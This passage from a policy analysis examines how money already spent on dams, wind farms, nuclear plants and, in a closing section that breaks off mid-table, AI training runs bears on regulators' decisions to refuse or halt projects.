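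The dam's near-completion may have helped the case for finishing it. Tennessee's members of Congress sent the committee a poll in which 82% of 13,046 respondents favoured completion, but the question began by telling them that the dam was 95% complete. The poll is also weak evidence of local opinion because the questionnaire went to 190,000 households and only about 7% replied.

Congress may have supported Tellico for reasons other than sunk costs. It had first voted money for the dam in 1966, before construction began. TVA also forecast higher total wages in the area with the reservoir than without it, though slightly fewer jobs. Whatever TVA had already spent, a Tennessee politician could reasonably want the local benefits while the country's taxpayers paid the remaining bill. The spending mattered only if Congress would have been less willing to exempt the same dam before construction.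 It probably would have been, but Tellico alone can't prove that.

The harm was also smaller than the committee had feared. Biologists moved snail darters to other rivers, and the government later changed the fish's status from endangered to threatened. The committee's staff had known that such transplants might work but warned that they might fail.

### Fosen: a strict ruling without a remedy

Norway's energy regulator licensed the Roan and Storheia wind farms in 2010, and the energy ministry confirmed the licences in 2013. The sites lie on winter pastures where Sami herders graze reindeer. The herders objected from the start, but the company built under an "advance possession" decision, which let it take over the land before the courts had settled compensation.

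One group of herders challenged the Storheia licence in court before the turbines were running, and lost at the first level in August 2017. Higher courts declined to take up the question because Norwegian procedure required the herders to wait for a ruling on compensation first. Roan's 71 turbines started up in 2019, and Storheia's 80 were complete in 2020. The two wind farms were part of a $1.3 billion development, according to ArcticToday's *Two Norway wind farms lose their licenses*.

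On 11 October 2021 all eleven justices who heard the case found the licences invalid because the wind farms violated Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right of minorities to enjoy their own culture. In *HR-2021-1975-S* (Supreme Court of Norway, 2021), Justice Bergsjø wrote that the article left no room to weigh the herders' right against the interests of the majority. Only another basic right, such as the right to a healthy environment, could count against theirs, and he found no such conflict because Norway could have built less harmful wind farms elsewhere. When the regulator chose among several projects in 2009, a key factor was how far the planning of each had progressed, so Roan and Storheia seem to have benefited from planning already done, even before construction began.

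The appeal court had tried to keep the licences valid by awarding each of the two herding groups about 44.6 million kroner, largely so that they could feed reindeer in enclosures during the winter. The Supreme Court rejected this solution. Nobody in Norway had tried keeping half a herd in a small fenced area for about 90 days each winter, and the justices doubted that it was compatible with Sami herding culture.

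The Fosen judgment was the first time Sami parties had won a Supreme Court case about a development project by relying on human rights, according to the Norwegian National Human Rights Institution's *About the wind farms on Fosen and the Supreme Court judgment*. But the case had reached the court as a dispute over compensation, and the court formally ruled only that the compensation proceedings were inadmissible. It did not order the company to stop or remove the turbines. The herders also lost the compensation they had won in the lower courts, because a court can't set compensation for an invalid expropriation.

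The government, whose ministry had confirmed the licences, had to decide what to do with 151 working turbines. Motvind, a Norwegian group that campaigns against wind power, reported that the government said it was working to make the permit valid. The turbines kept running. The southern herders settled in December 2023 and the northern herders in March 2024, in return for yearly payments and extra winter pasture.

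The justices did not consider the cost of the wind farms in their ruling, but those who had to decide on a remedy did. The strict rule still put the herders in a much stronger negotiating position, because the company and the state could not ignore their claim. It is unclear whether the court would have been as strict if a finding of invalidity had automatically meant dismantling the turbines. A similar ruling in 2017 would have given the government a much easier choice, because neither wind farm was operating yet.

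### Revolution Wind: a refusal without reasons

In the United States, the developers of Revolution Wind had all their federal and state permits by 2023, and a formal agreement with the Defense Department about national security, according to NS Energy's *US court lifts suspension on Revolution Wind project construction*. Work began that year on the $6.2 billion project, led by the Danish company Ørsted, with 65 turbines planned. On 22 August 2025, when the project was about 80% complete, the Interior Department's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management ordered the developers to stop.

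The Bond Buyer's *Judge rules in favor of wind project stalled by Trump* reported that the bureau cited national security and interference with other uses of the sea. The bureau gave no details. Officials were plainly willing to halt an expensive project, contrary to Edgerton's 1960 prediction. But they served a president who opposed offshore wind, and they had no stake in defending the approval because the previous administration had granted it.

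Judge Royce Lamberth lifted the stop-work order against Revolution Wind on 22 September. He called it "the height of arbitrary and capricious action" because the government had made no factual findings, according to WBUR (2025). E&E News' *Judge overturns stop-work order for Revolution Wind* reported him saying that the issues the government raised had been under review for years during permitting, and that the government had not explained why the project no longer complied with its permit.

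To get a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while a case continues, a company must show that it will probably win and that, without the order, it will suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. The missing reasons satisfied the first requirement. On the second, Lamberth noted that Ørsted was losing at least $2.3 million a day and might lose access to a specialised ship. These were future losses, not money already spent. Past spending still mattered indirectly, because a developer with ships and crews at sea loses far more each day than one that has not begun construction.

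The government let its deadline to appeal pass in November, according to Connecticut Public's *Revolution Wind work goes on as Trump administration misses deadline* (2025). On 22 December it tried again, halting five offshore wind projects and this time citing classified information about military radar. Judge Lamberth blocked the order for Revolution Wind on 12 January 2026, when the project was 87% complete. Officials had learned of the information in November but didn't act until late December, which made it hard to believe there was an emergency. Newsmax's *D.C. Judge Blocks Trump Order Halting Wind Farm Project* (2026) quotes from his test for a lawful suspension, which requires an emergency and proof of a specific harm "that cannot be averted short of a total stop". An agency would therefore have to consider milder measures before halting work.

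The developers told the court that they had at least 41 days of work left and that their ship had to leave on 22 February, exactly 41 days after the ruling. They installed the last turbine in September 2026, so missing the date evidently did not end the project, although the delay may have been costly.

### The developer's case

The companies had good grounds for complaint. According to Bloomberg Government's *Orsted Venture Wins Court Ruling to Restart Wind Farm Work*, they argued that the government had denied them due process by abruptly blocking work after years of joint planning. They had settled the objections before spending most of the money, as an early gate is supposed to encourage. If an agency can stop such a project without giving reasons, early approval is worth little, and lenders will charge the next developer for the risk. Utilities made a similar complaint to Congress in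 1954. Protection against arbitrary refusal also stops a government from using safety or security as a pretext against an industry it dislikes.

The same protection can hinder a justified refusal. An agency that discovers a danger late must gather evidence while the developer's losses mount, and those losses help the developer get an injunction. This seems acceptable when the agency has already approved the project, but the case for protecting a company that built without approval is much weaker.

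### A third attempt

On 9 October 2026 the government asked Lamberth to send the 2023 approval back to the Interior Department for review, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Asks Court to Let It Re-Evaluate Revolution Wind's COP*. It made the request in a lawsuit by Green Oceans, a group that opposes the wind farm. The government argued that the bureau had approved the project despite expecting major impacts on fishing, scientific surveys and other uses of the sea.

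Moritz reported in *Offshore Revolution Wind development is now fully operational* that the wind farm reached full commercial operation the same month and that the request was still pending in early November. If Lamberth grants it, Revolution Wind could, much like the wind farms at Fosen, be running while the government decides whether its approval was sound. American judges can leave a faulty approval in force while the agency corrects it, and they consider how disruptive cancelling the approval would be. Cancelling it would be more disruptive now than when the turbines were half built.

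Congress may yet limit such challenges. According to The Maritime Executive, Democratic senators agreed to support wider permitting reform only if attacks on renewable projects that already had permits stopped, and the new filing put that compromise at risk.

### Would better reasons have helped?

| | Tellico | Fosen | Revolution Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ruled against it | Supreme Court, then a cabinet-level committee | Supreme Court | Interior Department, twice |
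| Ground | Danger to a species; a reasonable alternative | Herders' right to their culture | National security |
| Who kept the project going | Congress | The government and company, then settlements | A federal trial judge |
| Result | Reservoir filled | Turbines never stopped | Fully operational in October 2026 |

Better reasons would have made the most difference at Revolution Wind. Lamberth said what evidence he would need, and a documented radar hazard might have satisfied him. Even that would probably have led to limits on the turbines' operation rather than a permanent ban, because his test favoured milder measures.

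At Tellico, by contrast, the committee had held hearings, compared the options in detail and voted unanimously. It is hard to see what more it could have written, but Congress did not have to answer its reasons. A careful record protects a refusal in court, where judges have to review the reasoning, but does little to stop legislators who want the project.

The Norwegian justices' reasoning held up, and their ruling lacked only an order to carry it out. The decisions against Shoreham and Zwentendorf lasted because New York paid Shoreham's owner to give up the plant and Austria's parliament wrote the voters' rejection of Zwentendorf into law.

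## Can the law make officials ignore money already spent?

Brennan wrote in 1961 that one company, PRDC, was building "at its own risk". The NRC has since turned that warning into a general at-risk clause and added a ban on considering sunk costs.

### The American at-risk clause

The newest version, published on 30 March 2026, is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limited work authorizations*. A limited work authorization lets a company start on a nuclear plant before it has the main permit (a construction permit, or a combined licence to build and run the plant). The company may drive piles, place backfill and concrete in the excavation, and lay the foundation. Under paragraph (c), this work is "entirely at the risk of the applicant". When the NRC later decides on the main permit, its environmental review must not address the company's sunk costs, and the officer presiding over a contested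 hearing must not consider them. The NRC's earlier findings about the foundation work do carry over.

The clause applies only to the decision whether to build. It doesn't cover the stage that worried Humphrey and Douglas most, when a company with a construction permit has finished a plant and wants an operating licence. Foundations are a small part of the cost of a nuclear plant, so the NRC has banned considering sunk costs at the point where they are least likely to matter. For a finished plant, the nearest equivalent is still the 1961 concession.

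Some early spending may also fall outside the ban. The ban's wording dates from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Limited Work Authorizations for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007), a rule issued after the industry complained that the old procedure needlessly added 18 months to construction schedules. Under the rule, a company can excavate the site without NRC authorization. The company also doesn't need authorization to assemble and test components in an on-site workshop, as long as it does not install them. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers money spent on either activity.

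The campaign groups Public Citizen and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service objected that letting work begin before a plant had a licence would confirm to the public that licensing was "a sham". The NRC replied that it had issued such authorizations for over 30 years, and that a separate hearing on early work could help opponents with little money focus on fewer issues. This answers the groups' additional complaint about complexity, but not the suspicion that early work makes approval more likely.

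It is also unclear what ignoring the money means when the NRC weighs costs against benefits in its environmental review. Suppose the foundation accounts for 0.5 of the cost in the earlier example, where a plant costs 5 to build and yields 6. If officials leave out the 0.5, as British ministers left out construction costs at Sellafield, finishing the plant costs 4.5 and the project passes if its harm is below a limit of 1.5. If they decide as though nobody had started building, the limit stays at 1. The clause fits the second reading better because it gives the authorization "no bearing" on the main permit, but a bare ban on considering sunk costs could mean either. The difference is small for a foundation, but for a finished plant the limit would be 6 on the first reading and 1 on the second.

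The regulation also requires the company to restore the site within 18 months if it gives up or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refuses the permit. According to the NRC, the main purpose is to deal with the piles and remove the foundation, and the company need not undo earlier work such as the excavation. This makes a refusal easier in one respect, because no half-built structure would remain to embarrass the agency. The company also knows in advance that it may have to pay for both construction and demolition. But demolition is a future cost that arises only if the permit is refused, so a regulator that counted everyone's costs would have slightly more reason to approve.

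### Derrybrien: a fine for every day of delay

The Derrybrien wind farm in County Galway, Ireland, is one of the few finished projects that an authority has refused for good. A subsidiary of ESB, the state-controlled electricity company, owned the farm, which had 70 turbines on the Slieve Aughty mountains. During construction in 2003, a landslide pushed thousands of cubic metres of peat down the mountain, according to RTÉ's *Substitute consent refused for controversial Galway wind farm*.

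In 2008 the European Union's Court of Justice held that Ireland had broken EU law because a developer had built a wind farm without a prior environmental impact assessment, according to Irish Legal News' *Ireland no longer being fined €15,000 per day over wind farm*. The turbines, which had started up in 2006, kept running. In November 2019 the Court fined Ireland €5 million for failing to act on the earlier judgment, plus €15,000 for every further day it failed to do so.

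The Court did not demand that Ireland close the wind farm. A minister explained in an answer published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2021) that Ireland would comply once the project had gone through a retrospective assessment, known in Irish law as substitute consent. In its 2008 judgment, the Court accepted that EU law allows governments to approve a project afterwards in exceptional cases, provided that developers cannot use this to get round the rules.

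ESB applied for substitute consent for the Derrybrien wind farm in August 2020, and the planning board refused it on 4 February 2022. The European Commission accepted the refusal as compliance, according to the Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case*. By then the daily fines had added up to €12.2 million, bringing Ireland's total bill to €17.2 million. In October 2022 the government ruled out restarting the turbines, RTÉ reported, and ESB planned to dismantle them.

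In the Fosen case, Norway's Supreme Court found the licences invalid but ordered nobody to do anything. Derrybrien was different because the Irish parliament could not overrule the EU court, and the state was fined for each day it did nothing. The fines, about €5.5 million a year, were small relative to the national budget, but the Commission sent a new demand for every six months of delay, so ministers had to keep explaining the matter. The state also controlled the wind farm's owner. If the owner had been a private company, taxpayers might have kept paying the fines while the company kept the revenue.

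The fines forced a decision but not necessarily a refusal, since an approval based on an adequate assessment should also have ended them. When the board refused, the turbines were about 16 years old, and wind turbines commonly last 20 to 25 years. Closing them destroyed far less value than it would have in 2006, and the owner had already received most of the income it could expect. A board facing a brand-new wind farm might have found refusal much harder.

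### India: a ban that lasted six months

India's Supreme Court tried a stricter rule in 2025, and soon had to consider how the rule would affect existing buildings. Since 2006, developers of many kinds of project have needed environmental clearance before they start work. Many started without it, and the government let them apply afterwards. In 2017 it opened a six-month window, later extended, for projects already in breach. A 2021 government memorandum allowed such applications with no closing date.

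The 2021 terms, set out in Mondaq's *Understanding Vanashakti's Ramifications From A Real Estate Standpoint*, could be costly for developers. If the authorities could never have approved a project, its developer had to demolish or close it. Other developers had to stop work until they had clearance, repair environmental damage, and pay 1% of the project's cost plus 0.25% of turnover during the violation. Those who reported themselves paid half. But the 1% charge on a ₹1,000 crore project (a crore is ten million rupees) is only ₹10 crore. A developer that expected to earn ₹100 crore by opening a year early might willingly pay it, unless a long stoppage used up the time saved.

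Vanashakti, an environmental group based in Mumbai, challenged both schemes. The Court ruled three times:

| Date | Judges | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | Two | Struck down both schemes and barred clearance after the fact |
| 18 November 2025 | Three, by 2–1 | Recalled the May ruling and ordered a new hearing |
| 29 July 2026 | Three, unanimously | Upheld the 2017 scheme; struck down the 2021 scheme, but only for the future |

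The majority in November recalled the May judgment on the ground that it had overlooked earlier decisions of the Court, according to Mondaq's *The Law Comes Full Circle*. Chief Justice B.R. Gavai also warned of the demolition of complete or nearly complete projects that the public had paid for, as quoted in Article 14's *Real Estate Projects Worth Thousands Of Crores Faced Demolitions*. The majority observed that without the recall, "thousands of crores of rupees would go waste", according to Mint's *SC quashes 2021 OM*.

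Justice Ujjal Bhuyan, who had also sat on the bench in May, dissented. According to Verdictum, he wrote that the recall "overlooks the very fundamentals of environmental jurisprudence" and that the Court should not retreat from sound environmental law while Delhi's smog was a daily reminder of pollution. The majority had concentrated on hospitals and airports. Sparing an unlawful hospital attracts much more sympathy than sparing a block of luxury flats, but an association of property developers had asked for the review, and its members stood to benefit from the same ruling.

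In July 2026, the judges ruled more carefully. They held that developers must get clearance first and closed both schemes to new applicants, but they left clearances already granted in force. Mishra, in *Supreme Court bars executive route for post-facto environmental clearances*, reports that public projects worth nearly ₹20,000 crore, a little over $2 billion, had been at risk of demolition, including a 962-bed hospital in Odisha. The judges reasoned that these projects were lawful except for the missing formal clearance, and that demolishing and rebuilding them would therefore do more environmental harm than it prevented.

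This is hard to fault as a forward-looking comparison, provided the projects would have received clearance anyway. But an assessment before construction might have led developers to move or redesign a building, and by 2026 it was too late for that. Down To Earth's *SC's decision to recall Vanashakti judgement risks making prior environmental clearance optional* had warned of this loss of "preventative power". Sparing the buildings was also unfair to competitors who had waited for clearance. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court weighs public good in post-facto environmental nod debate* reports that at a hearing in March, Vanashakti's lawyer asked what then happened to "the diligent person" who had obtained clearance before starting.

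The Court struck down the 2021 scheme only for the future, which tried to spare those who had already built while deterring others. The deterrent works only if developers believe that no further amnesty will come. Roy reports in *Centre can't grant retrospective Environmental Clearance through OM route* that the government may still issue a "narrowly tailored amnesty notification" in exceptional cases. The 2017 window was also supposed to be a one-off, but an open-ended scheme followed four years later. On 30 September 2026 the environment ministry told its expert bodies to resume work on old applications but accept no new ones, according to The Indian Express' *Centre to resume appraising post-facto green clearance cases after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). An Indian developer could reasonably guess that enough finished buildings would win another exception, much as the householders on Kydland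 and Prescott's flood plain expect protection once they have built.

In May 2018, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice barred the "accomplished fact" argument from environmental cases in its precept 613, according to *Direito ambiental e fato consumado* (2021).

### Reasons on paper and reasons in fact

An instruction to ignore sunk costs usefully limits what applicants may argue and what officials may write. A company cannot openly argue that refusal would waste its investment, and opponents have grounds for appeal if the regulator mentions that waste. Lenders also know beforehand that the regulator has promised them nothing.

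But no instruction about reasons can do much about an official who reads doubtful evidence generously, knowingly or not, and never mentions money.

A ban might make the pressure harder to detect. Because Gavai wrote about the cost of demolition in his judgment, critics could attack his reasoning and Bhuyan could answer it in a dissent. If Indian law had forbidden him to mention the cost, he could have cited only the overlooked precedents as his reason for recalling the May ruling, and nobody could have told whether the cost had influenced him.

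A clause telling officials to ignore money already spent also doesn't bind a legislature. Congress could exempt a nuclear plant from the NRC's rules, as it exempted the Tellico Dam from the Endangered Species Act. The NRC itself can amend its regulation.

### What bonds and insurance could add

A bond can support a rule that officials might otherwise be reluctant to enforce. It is a deposit or bank guarantee that a developer provides in advance and forfeits under agreed conditions. The NRC's regulation on limited work requires a restoration plan but doesn't mention a bond. If a refusal bankrupted the company, the foundation might stay in the ground or the public might have to pay to remove it. India's 2021 scheme required a bank guarantee for environmental repairs, but developers provided it only after they had broken the law and applied for clearance.

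A bond for the cost of restoration would fix that weakness, though it would probably deter few developers. In the worked example, the developer builds if it thinks the chance of approval is above about 83%. Having to forfeit a bond of 3 on refusal would raise that threshold to about 89%. A company that felt sure of approval would still build.

The bond also would not remove the regulator's own reason to approve. It moves money from the developer to somebody else without making the idle plant any less wasteful, so a regulator that counts everyone's losses equally faces the same choice as before. The money could still reduce outside pressure if it compensated workers or customers who would lose from a refusal. It should not go into the government's general budget, because officials would then have a financial reason to refuse safe projects.

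Compulsory insurance against the harm from running the plant looks more promising, because it changes what the developer earns from approval. If the developer in the example had to pay a fair price of 3 for insurance covering the plant's whole harm of 3, it would lose 2 even with approval (6 − 5 − 3 = −2). It would therefore not build, and no official would have to refuse a finished plant.

The insurance requirement can deter construction only if the developer expects to pay the premium before it starts building. Once the plant exists, the 5 has already been spent, and running the plant still brings in 3 after paying the insurer. A government would therefore not stop the plant from opening by introducing the requirement late, and it would not deter anyone from building if it might later waive the requirement.

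Insurers also have to be able to estimate the harm and pay for it, which is hardest for rare disasters. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only a fraction of the damage a serious reactor accident might cause. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability and committed the federal government to covering most of it. PRDC was building Fermi 1 at the time, and like the rest of the industry it never had to pay a premium that reflected the full risk.

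## What happened when nuclear licensing moved the decision before construction?

On 18 April 1989, two days before it voted to license Shoreham, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published regulations, known as Part 52, that let a company get permission to build and run a nuclear plant in a single decision before construction. This permission is called a combined licence. The agency said in the Federal Register that it aimed to make it possible to resolve safety and environmental issues "before plants are built ...".

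The long proceedings at Shoreham and Seabrook helped bring about the change. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), they revived interest in simpler licensing because the process seemed to be deterring utilities. Seabrook's owners applied for a construction permit in 1973 and got an operating licence in 1990. The owners of Yankee Rowe, a much smaller plant in Massachusetts, had completed both steps between 1956 and 1960 without protest.

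### One decision and a checklist

The combined licence works like this, with the first two steps optional:

1. A reactor designer asks the NRC to certify a standard design. The NRC reviews it, takes public comments and certifies it by rule, so that many plants can use it.
2. A company asks for an early site permit, which settles most questions about a location for 10 to 20 years.
3. The company applies for the combined licence. The NRC holds a public hearing and must find reasonable assurance that the company will build and run the plant in line with the law. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must carry out, with a pass mark for each, called an acceptance criterion.
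4. The company builds the plant and carries out the tests. It may start the reactor once the NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria.

Congress added the combined licence to the Atomic Energy Act in October 1992. The U.S. Code's *Construction permits and operating licenses* now contains both the old and new tests. Under the old two-step process, the NRC must find that a finished plant will operate in conformity with the Act, and anyone may try to show "good cause" why a licence would breach the Act. For a plant with a combined licence, the NRC need only find that the plant meets the acceptance criteria.

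According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper, opponents can still get a hearing after construction, but only if they first produce evidence that the plant fails a criterion. At Byron, by contrast, the company initially lost because it had to prove that its inspectors were competent. The 1992 law also lets the NRC allow a plant to run during such a hearing if it is satisfied that the public is adequately protected. This makes a dispute like Shoreham's, which was about emergency planning, less likely to keep a finished plant idle. The new process also settles most emergency-planning issues before construction.

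### One rule, two opposite aims

The idea came from industry in 1954. Paul McQuillen, who represented the Detroit Edison group that later became PRDC, asked Congress for a single licence that would state in advance every condition a company had to meet before it ran a reactor. The chairman of the committee considering the bill thought it already allowed this. Twelve days later the committee added a clause letting the Atomic Energy Commission combine licences. In 1989 the NRC relied on that exchange to argue that it had always had the power to issue a combined licence.

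The Commission kept the two-step process anyway. Walker and Wellock write that its officials accepted that letting construction begin with safety questions unresolved was debatable, but saw no other way for the country to develop nuclear power quickly.

By 1989 the utilities' main concern was the hearing after construction. The NRC's draft rule would have let opponents argue at that hearing that significant new information required a change to the design or the site. The utilities' trade body, NUMARC, replied that nobody could seriously consider ordering a plant under such uncertainty. The NRC dropped the provision. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, objected that a proceeding without uncertainty was a sham. The NRC answered that it had moved the uncertainty to the start of the process rather than removing it.

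Another group, Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, said that each side would have a 50% chance of winning a perfectly fair proceeding. The NRC pointed out that if opponents could contest every design issue twice at those odds, they would win 75% of the time. That is correct only if the second hearing is as open as the first. Suppose sunk-cost pressure cuts the chance of refusal to 5% once the plant is finished. The opponents' overall chance is then 52.5%, only 2.5 percentage points more than with a single hearing. But a bank financing the plant still faces a 5% chance of losing it after it is built.

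Humphrey and Douglas had wanted a full safety finding before construction to protect the public. The utilities accepted that finding in exchange for a much narrower check afterwards. But the law could require a full finding both before and after construction. Critics who asked for this were consistent, though the NRC suggested otherwise, because an early finding guards against sunk-cost pressure and a later one can reflect what people have learned since.

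The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the narrower check in July 1992. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC* (1992), the judges noted that anyone could petition the NRC to change a combined licence, even after construction, and could challenge its answer in court. But a petitioner has to persuade the NRC to reopen its own decision, which the League of Women Voters tried and failed to do at Byron.

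### Vogtle: licensed in 2012, finished in 2024

Southern Nuclear received the first combined licence in February 2012, for two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia. It had applied for a site permit in August 2006 (S&P Global, 2024) and for the combined licence in 2008. The NRC certified the reactor design, Westinghouse's AP1000, only two months before it issued the licence (American Nuclear Society, *A series of firsts delivers new Plant Vogtle units*, 2025).

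The commissioners voted 4–1. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment that the company would make any changes prompted by the 2011 Fukushima disaster before it ran the reactors. His colleagues thought the NRC could order such changes separately. Their disagreement shows an unavoidable weakness of deciding early, since important evidence may arrive during the regulator's review or just after it.

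Even with the decision moved earlier, some spending came before it. Southern signed its construction contract in 2008, and work at the site began in 2009, according to the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. The NRC allows some early work at the company's own risk.

The results were as follows:

| | Original plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 in commercial operation | 2016 | July 2023 |
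| Unit 4 in commercial operation | 2017 | April 2024 |
| Cost of both | $14 billion | More than $30 billion |

The planned dates come from CleanTechnica's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 Begins Commercial Operation* (2024), and both cost figures come from Axios' *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations* (2024). Associated Press' *Georgia's second nuclear reactor comes online* (2024) gives a final cost of around $35 billion.

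The licensing change probably did not cause the overrun at Vogtle. Shoreham and Seabrook had also gone far over budget under the two-step system. Vogtle's builders started with much of the detailed engineering unfinished, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017. An early safety decision protects a company from being refused after it has built the plant, but not from other causes of loss.

The check at the end of construction still had some force. In 2021, NRC inspectors found that workers had not properly separated some safety-related cables in Vogtle Unit 3, and the company had to redo the work. In August 2022, the NRC found that the unit met its acceptance criteria and let the company load fuel. As at Byron, the result was a delay while workers repaired the fault. The NRC did not have to decide at Vogtle what to do about a finished reactor with a fault that nobody could repair. A company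 that can't meet a criterion may also ask the agency to amend it, so sunk-cost pressure could still affect the outcome by influencing the criteria.

### V.C. Summer: abandoned with a licence

The V.C. Summer project in South Carolina received combined licences for two reactors of the same design in March 2012. Its owners abandoned the project on 31 July 2017, after spending about $9 billion. The NRC had not refused them any approval. Westinghouse's bankruptcy had left the owners to bear further cost increases themselves, and they decided the reactors were no longer worth finishing.

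Five months later, Georgia's elected Public Service Commission voted to let Vogtle continue, with the same design and the same bankrupt supplier. Because the NRC had settled the safety case early, the decision about what to do with a half-built plant fell largely to the owners and the officials who set electricity prices in both states. The sunk-cost pressure remained, but it moved to those officials. This may be an improvement, since they are supposed to weigh costs and a safety regulator is not.

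The NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors. The two at Vogtle are running, and the two at V.C. Summer stand unfinished. When Vogtle's last unit opened, the EIA counted no reactors under construction in the country, which means no company had begun building the other ten. One of the ten is Fermi 3, planned for the same site as PRDC's old reactor. The licence holders lost far less on these ten than they would have on half-built plants. Licensing before construction has this advantage even when the regulator approves, because the owner can reconsider before spending most of the money.

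### What an early decision costs

A regulator cannot fully approve a plant until its design is complete. The NRC had always asked for less technical detail at the construction permit stage than it expected before operation. According to Walker and Wellock, the commissioners, their staff and the reactor makers argued at length about what counted as an "essentially complete design". They settled on a sliding scale that requires a company to supply more detail about the parts that matter more to safety.

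A company that wins approval for a detailed design must then build that design. Under the 1989 rule, it needs an exemption to change anything described in the design certification. It can make many other changes without prior approval, under the rules that already applied to existing plants. NUMARC wanted that freedom for the certified parts too, citing the practicalities of construction. The NRC refused because frequent changes would undo the standardisation that was supposed to make plants safer.

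NUMARC's worry proved reasonable at Vogtle. In 2012 NRC inspectors found that the steel bars in Unit 3's foundation did not match the approved design, and the company could not pour the concrete until the agency approved an amendment in early 2013. Well over a hundred more amendments followed. To avoid stopping work each time, the NRC let the company go ahead with some changes at its own risk while officials reviewed them. This brought back, on a small scale, the practice of building before approval that the new system was meant to end. But each change involved only one part of the plant, so a refusal would have meant some rework rather than an idle reactor.

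The rule also binds the regulator. While a certification lasts, the NRC may change the design only to enforce the regulations that applied at certification or to ensure adequate protection. If it later discovers a cheap improvement to a design that is already adequately safe, it can't require it. Investors value this limit, but it would be dangerous if the regulator had badly misjudged the design.

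### Refusals before construction

The NRC has refused applications for combined licences. According to Utility Dive, it turned down Calvert Cliffs 3, a 1,500-megawatt plant proposed in Maryland, because US law forbids foreign ownership or control of a reactor. The applicant, UniStar, belonged entirely to Électricité de France, a company mostly owned by the French government.

The NRC refused Calvert Cliffs 3 under a rule about the owner's nationality, so the refusal is poor evidence of firmness about safety. But it shows how a fixed rule is easier to enforce before construction. If UniStar's partner had sold out after the plant was finished, officials would have had to keep a working power station idle because of who owned it, and they would have been under strong pressure to find a way round the rule.

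In January 2022 the NRC denied a combined licence for Aurora, a very small reactor that Oklo planned to build in Idaho. The agency said that Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and about which of the reactor's systems mattered to safety. The denial was not final, because Oklo could apply again, but the agency did reject an incomplete safety case when there was no existing reactor to create pressure for approval.

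Neither case proves that the NRC would have approved the same project if it had already been built. The applicants also had much less to lose than Byron's owner, and that alone would have made them fight less hard.

### Kemmerer and the return to two steps

TerraPower returned to the older process for its plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, and applied for a construction permit in March 2024. NRC staff finished their technical review in less than 18 months, according to the American Public Power Association, and NRC (2026) announced the permit on 4 March. Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026) reported in April that construction had officially begun.

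The reactor uses liquid sodium as coolant, as Fermi 1 did, and will produce 345 megawatts of electricity. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant* reports that a store of molten salt can raise output to 500 megawatts when demand is high. The U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor* (2026) calls the permit the first that the NRC has issued for a commercial power reactor not cooled by ordinary water. Fermi 1 got its permit from the NRC's predecessor.

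TerraPower still needs an operating licence, so the NRC will have to rule on the reactor after the company has paid for it. The federal government has also agreed to contribute up to $2 billion, a much larger stake than the Atomic Energy Commission had in PRDC. But the money comes from the Department of Energy, which, unlike the Commission, does not license plants.

Other developers of new designs, including X-energy, have also applied for construction permits first. The attraction is fairly clear, since a company can start building while it finishes the details, without committing to a design it will probably want to change. The regulations allow either choice. Under the July 2026 version of eCFR's *Combined Licenses*, an applicant can still apply for the single licence, and may use a certified design but doesn't have to.

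### When nobody can know enough beforehand

The AP1000 was a new version of a familiar kind of reactor, and the NRC could judge it partly from decades of experience with water-cooled plants. In 1989, the agency had doubted that it could judge more radical designs this way. It expected to require a prototype before certifying a reactor that did not use ordinary water, and thought it was very unlikely to certify any advanced design on analysis alone.

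A prototype requirement helps with the second plant and later ones, but the evidence for a full early finding doesn't exist until someone builds the first. The regulator can refuse approval until the developer knows more, as with Aurora, or allow construction on partial evidence and keep a real decision for the end, as with Fermi 1 and Kemmerer. The second choice brings back the pressure that Humphrey described. It may be milder at Kemmerer than at Fermi 1, because American government laboratories have since run sodium-cooled reactors for many years, so the NRC has less to find out during construction.

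In 1989, the Union of Concerned Scientists also warned that requiring prototypes only for unfamiliar designs would lead companies to choose familiar ones, even over new designs that might be safer. It wanted the NRC to certify only advanced designs. The NRC declined, partly because it considered existing designs very safe already.

A smaller prototype would reduce the amount at stake. In the worked example, where the plant costs 5, officials tolerate 5 more units of harm at the late gate than at the early one. A test reactor that cost 0.5 would narrow that gap to 0.5, and refusing to let it run would waste little. But some faults may appear only in a full-size reactor. The NRC suggested easing the cost of a full-scale prototype by splitting it among several utilities and licensing the reactor to sell electricity. That would make the test affordable, but it would also give the owners a power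 station to defend if the test went badly.

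## How much money is sunk by the time an AI model is trained?

The money a refusal would waste is harder to estimate for an AI model than for a reactor, because developers publish little about their costs and would lose only part of what they have spent.

### The final training run

The most obvious cost is the final training run, the computation that produces the version a company releases. Researchers usually estimate how many hours of chip time the run took and multiply by a rental price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00 and that chips work at 15–35% of their theoretical speed in the main stage of training. For a hypothetical run of 10²⁶ calculations on the chip they used, those ranges give a cost between about $120 million and $560 million. Even when the exact size of a run is known,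 an estimate of its cost could therefore be off by a factor of almost five.

Denain and Wu work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending and progress in AI. They compared OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their computing costs before selling shares:

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 – September 2025 | July 2024 – June 2025 |
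| Computing for research and development | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
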